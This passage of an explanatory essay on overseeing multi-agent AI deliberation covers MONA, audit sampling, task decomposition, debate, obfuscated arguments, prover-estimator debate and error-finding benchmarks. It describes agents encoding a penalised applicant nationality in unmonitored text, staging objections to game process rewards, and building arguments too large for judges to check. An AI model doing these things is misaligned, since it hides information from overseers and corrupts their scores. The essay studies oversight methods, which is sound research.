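Messages between agents are harder to fake than private reasoning in one respect, because an agent can't use a fact it hasn't been told. So rewarding agents for putting facts in their messages seems safer than penalising what they write in private. But agents can hide information in messages too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised it for mentioning the applicant's nationality, which helped predict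 whether the loan would do well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in text that the monitor didn't penalise.

### Rewarding steps by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues' method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), prevented this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the total reward, including rewards for later steps. MONA trains each step only on its own reward, so the optimisation is myopic, but that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

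MONA would remove one reason to stage dissent. Suppose an agent can open either by reporting a fact or by raising a weak objection that it plans to withdraw. The overseer gives the fact 0.4 and the objection 0.2. Withdrawing the objection later would score 1.0 as a change of mind, while the turn after reporting the fact would score 0.5. Ordinary training adds the scores from both turns, so it favours the staged objection by 1.2 to 0.9. MONA counts only the opening turn's score when training that turn, so it favours the fact by 0.4 to 0.2.

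Farquhar and colleagues found that if the overseer's estimate depends on what happened after the step, agents can again learn to cheat over several steps, even under myopic training. MONA therefore excludes scores based on how often later continuations succeed, and it would exclude JudgePanel's discussion reward. It also can't prevent an agent from gaming a single step. If the overseer overrates a particular kind of objection, agents will learn to make it.

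Byrnes accepts that this approach solves one narrow problem, which is that training can teach AI systems to pursue harmful plans across several steps. He doubts that a system trained this way could do very difficult work. He imagines that an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design has no way to tell. To guide the project, the auditor would have to pick it out from thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere.

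Farquhar and colleagues also expect some loss of performance. They suggest that overseers could put great effort into their estimates, even using prediction markets or entire research projects, and they found that rough estimates can work well in simple settings. They recommend studying the method for future systems that far exceed human abilities, rather than using it on current ones. Byrnes thinks the method might not reduce the performance of current systems and might even improve it, so the disagreement is mainly about future systems.

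### Training, selecting and auditing

An overseer can use a process score to train the group, to select the best of several deliberations, or only to audit them. Suppose 1 transcript in 100 contains an imitation of good reasoning that wrongly gets the highest score.

| Use of the score | Chance that the resulting transcript contains the imitation |
|---|---|
| Audit a random transcript | 1% |
| Select the best of 4 | 4% |
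| Select the best of 100 | 63% |
| Train for 7 rounds, each of which doubles the odds of the imitation | 56% |

Selection therefore also rewards imitations of good reasoning, but the agents don't learn from it, and the overseer can limit the effect by choosing from a small number of transcripts. The size of the effect depends on how common the imitations are. Lightman and colleagues' scorer kept its advantage when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions, so wrong solutions with high scores must have been rare. Selection requires the group to deliberate several times for each decision. Training takes more work at first but can improve every later deliberation, though it can also make the agents imitate good reasoning habitually.

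An audit can reveal whether a score used for training still measures what it did at the start, but only if the audit uses criteria that played no part in training. For example, the overseer could train agents on whether they shared the facts in the record, and reserve private judgements and reruns with changed facts for the audit. Even then, if developers keep changing the training until the audit looks good, they are using the audit to select models, and could select one that has learned to fool it.

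## Reasoning too long or too difficult for the overseer to follow

An audit works only if the overseer can read the transcript and judge the reasoning in it. The overseer may lack the time to read it all or the skill to judge it. Hiring more readers solves a shortage of time but not of skill, since readers who know nothing about pumps can't tell whether an argument about pumps is sound.

### Reading a sample

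An overseer who is short of time can read a random sample. An overseer who reads 1% of the steps will find a single flawed step 1% of the time. If the transcript contains 50 flaws, scattered independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

The overseer needs to read about 6% of the steps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 flaws. If there is only one flaw, the overseer needs to read 95% of the steps to have the same chance of finding it.

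Sampling therefore measures general quality well but can easily miss a rare mistake. An overseer who reads 300 random steps and finds no flaw can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the steps are flawed. In a transcript of a million steps, that could still leave nearly 10,000 flaws, and a single flaw may be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

The overseer also has to decide what to sample. Scattered lines don't show whether anyone answered an objection, and every line of T2 looks fine when read alone. Whole conversations are more informative, but the flaws may be concentrated in a few of them. If all 50 flaws are in one conversation out of a hundred, an overseer who reads one conversation at random again has only a 1% chance of finding any.

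An AI system could read all of the reasoning and choose which steps the overseer sees. Suppose it flags 80% of flawed steps and 1% of sound ones. In a million steps with one flaw, it flags about 10,000. The overseer reads about as many steps as in a 1% random sample, but has an 80% chance of being shown the flaw instead of a 1% chance. This only helps if the AI system can recognise the flaw and the overseer can recognise it when shown.

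### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by proving that the equations can "blow up". This took them about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

If each agent wrote 1,000 words an hour throughout, they produced 880 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 29 working years to read them all, and 15 weeks to read 1%.

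Nobody had to do this to find out whether the proof was correct. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Writing and verifying this version took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that statement is far shorter than the agents' discussions.

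The check tests the product of the deliberation, so it is a form of outcome supervision. It would pass the same proof if the agents had ignored each other and one had been lucky. It also can't show where their ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, asked OpenAI whether its model had access to his sessions with the company's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and the proof's correctness is not evidence for or against that. A correct proof also doesn't mean that people understand the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that some mathematicians worry about AI weakening human understanding.

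Most decisions have no such check. If the same agents had spent 88 hours designing a pension system, a computer could verify their arithmetic but not their judgement about what pensioners need. The overseer would have to find the parts of the argument that matter and judge those.

### Breaking a question into parts

Ought recommends breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. To decide whether to take iron supplements, for example, a system could search for studies and assess whether each one addresses the question, is a randomised trial and has a low risk of bias. It would then combine the studies that pass. Someone who couldn't judge the final advice might still be able to check many of these assessments.

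Choosing the parts is itself a task, as Ought points out, so the overseer has to judge that choice too. If the search covers the benefits of iron but not its harms, every later answer can be right and the advice can still be bad. The T2 agents in effect split "Should we buy B?" into whether B is cheaper, quieter, lighter and easier to install. All four answers are correct, but the questions leave out everything in A's favour.

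Small errors in judging the parts also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts all being right, and the overseer judges each correctly 95% of the time, it judges all 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

### Letting an opponent find the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having an opponent choose which part of the reasoning the judge examines. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only that agent wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

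In an example debate, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging point against the other.

Debate can greatly reduce how much of a long argument the judge has to check. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. She states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A random sample of steps would need to include nearly the whole calculation to be as reliable.

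Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in which agents showed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. Debate needs some evidence that the agents can't lie about, since they can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

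A debate is also a poor model of how a group should deliberate. Under these rules, a debater who switches to a better answer loses, which would penalize the changes of mind that make T1 good. Suppose two of the T2 agents debate the choice. The agent arguing for A reveals its two private facts, but the agent arguing for B has an incentive to hide its own two because they also favor A. The judge hears four facts for B and two for A, and chooses B. An overseer would do better to let the group cooperate first, then give two other agents the full transcript and the record of what each member knew, and have them debate whether the group made a serious mistake.

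### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. One problem was that some debaters defended false answers with claims that were each correct but misleading together, so the researchers added a question about whether the claims together supported the answer. In T2, the overseer would ask whether four advantages of B are enough to choose it.

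They could not fix the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number.

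Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions they studied, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds honest and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends it with more claims of the same kind, until the argument is too large for anyone to search.

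The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments are often long too. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. If a conclusion depends on 60 claims all being true, and a judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 55% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can always reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

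Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, so it must either be small enough to search or fail only if it contains many flaws. In the sampling example, the overseer had a 39% chance of noticing a flaw when there were 50 and a 1% chance when there was one.

Another solution is to make the debater write out every step of its argument in a form that people can judge. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long to write, even when the version an AI system can judge is short.

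### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. A *prover* splits its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it got the direction right, and loses points if it didn't.

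Suppose the prover offers ten small claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. If all ten claims are true and a person can confirm this, the prover gains 0.1 every time. So the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw to stop the prover from gaining by an obfuscated argument.

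The estimator could abuse this by doubting everything. Ten true claims at 90% each imply only a 35% chance that all of them are true, if they are independent. The method therefore promises that an honest prover can win only if two assumptions hold:

- **The prover knows the answers.** It must be able to answer every smaller question correctly.
- **The argument is stable.** Small errors in the smaller claims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

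Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Three rounds would take on the order of 64 debates for the drug argument and 1,000 for the ten-claim argument.

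If the argument isn't stable, the estimator can still win against a false claim, but the prover may lose when defending a true one. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for the rest.

These results are theoretical. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each additional claim per round, although having many separate pieces of evidence is what makes an argument stable. The guarantee applies to average rewards, so the judge may still get a particular case wrong.

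An overseer can still use the idea of stability. In T1, A leads by six facts to four. If one of the facts for A turned out to be false, A would still win, but if two did, the options would tie. The overseer could reward the group for pointing this out.

### How well models find errors outside mathematics

All these methods need someone who can recognise a mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this, using material in which experts had marked the errors. The material covered medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The models had to identify whether the reasoning was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was.

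Finding the first error in a solution was often much harder than recognising that the solution was flawed. GPT-4o recognised 74.9% of flawed science solutions as flawed, but identified the first error in only 41.0%. An overseer who relied on GPT-4o could correctly reject a group's reasoning and still tell the group to fix the wrong thing.

The table shows how often two of the stronger models named the error that the experts had marked, with the results of other human experts for comparison.

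| Material | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 54.4% | 66.2% | 34.4% |
| Surgery | 81.5% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Law | 81.9% | 45.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 62.4% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about code that reach a wrong conclusion | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| Arguments about code that reach the right conclusion | 19.0% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

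Both models and people did badly on the T3 cases in the last row. Some of the difficulty may come from the test itself, because in most of these cases only one of the two experts had noticed any flaw. Clinicians also often disagreed about the medical questions, which makes the models' lead there less impressive. The results are also less certain because another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

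The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are probably better. Claude Fable 5, for example, caught most of the flaws in the mathematical solutions from Sun, Yeo and colleagues. But a judge can also raise too many false alarms, as the one used by Chen, Jiang and colleagues did on hospital cases, and an overseer who can't assess the subject would struggle to tell which warnings to ignore.

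### Whether form can replace content

An overseer who can't follow the content can still check the form of a discussion, such as whether members answered objections, cited sources and gave reasons for changing their minds. This can catch careless groups, but Fran and Amy's conversation would also pass, as it did under most of the grading methods. A group can also answer every objection clearly and politely while making an obfuscated argument.

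Criteria about the form of a deliberation are more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. Suppose half of all deliberations are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones answer the most serious objection. Seeing an answer then raises the chance that the reasoning is sound from 50% to 60%, while seeing none lowers it to 20%. Once training has taught every group to write some reply, the overseer learns nothing from seeing one.

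Demanding explicit reasons can also penalise real expertise. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they can't prove step by step to a layperson, because their confidence comes from experience. Recchia and colleagues add that when reasons are demanded, a debater may choose the answer that is easiest to defend over the one it thinks most likely. The hunch in T3 could reflect such expertise, but nothing in the transcript distinguishes it from a guess. An overseer could check how often the agent's earlier hunches were right.

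Some checks of form are harder to pass without good content. In Barnes and Christiano's work on debate, debaters exploited vague wording by changing what they claimed to have meant. The researchers' solution was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. An overseer of AI agents could likewise ask several saved copies of the agent that called B "easier to install" what it meant. A layperson who knows nothing about pumps can notice if the answers contradict each other, though consistent answers could still all be wrong.
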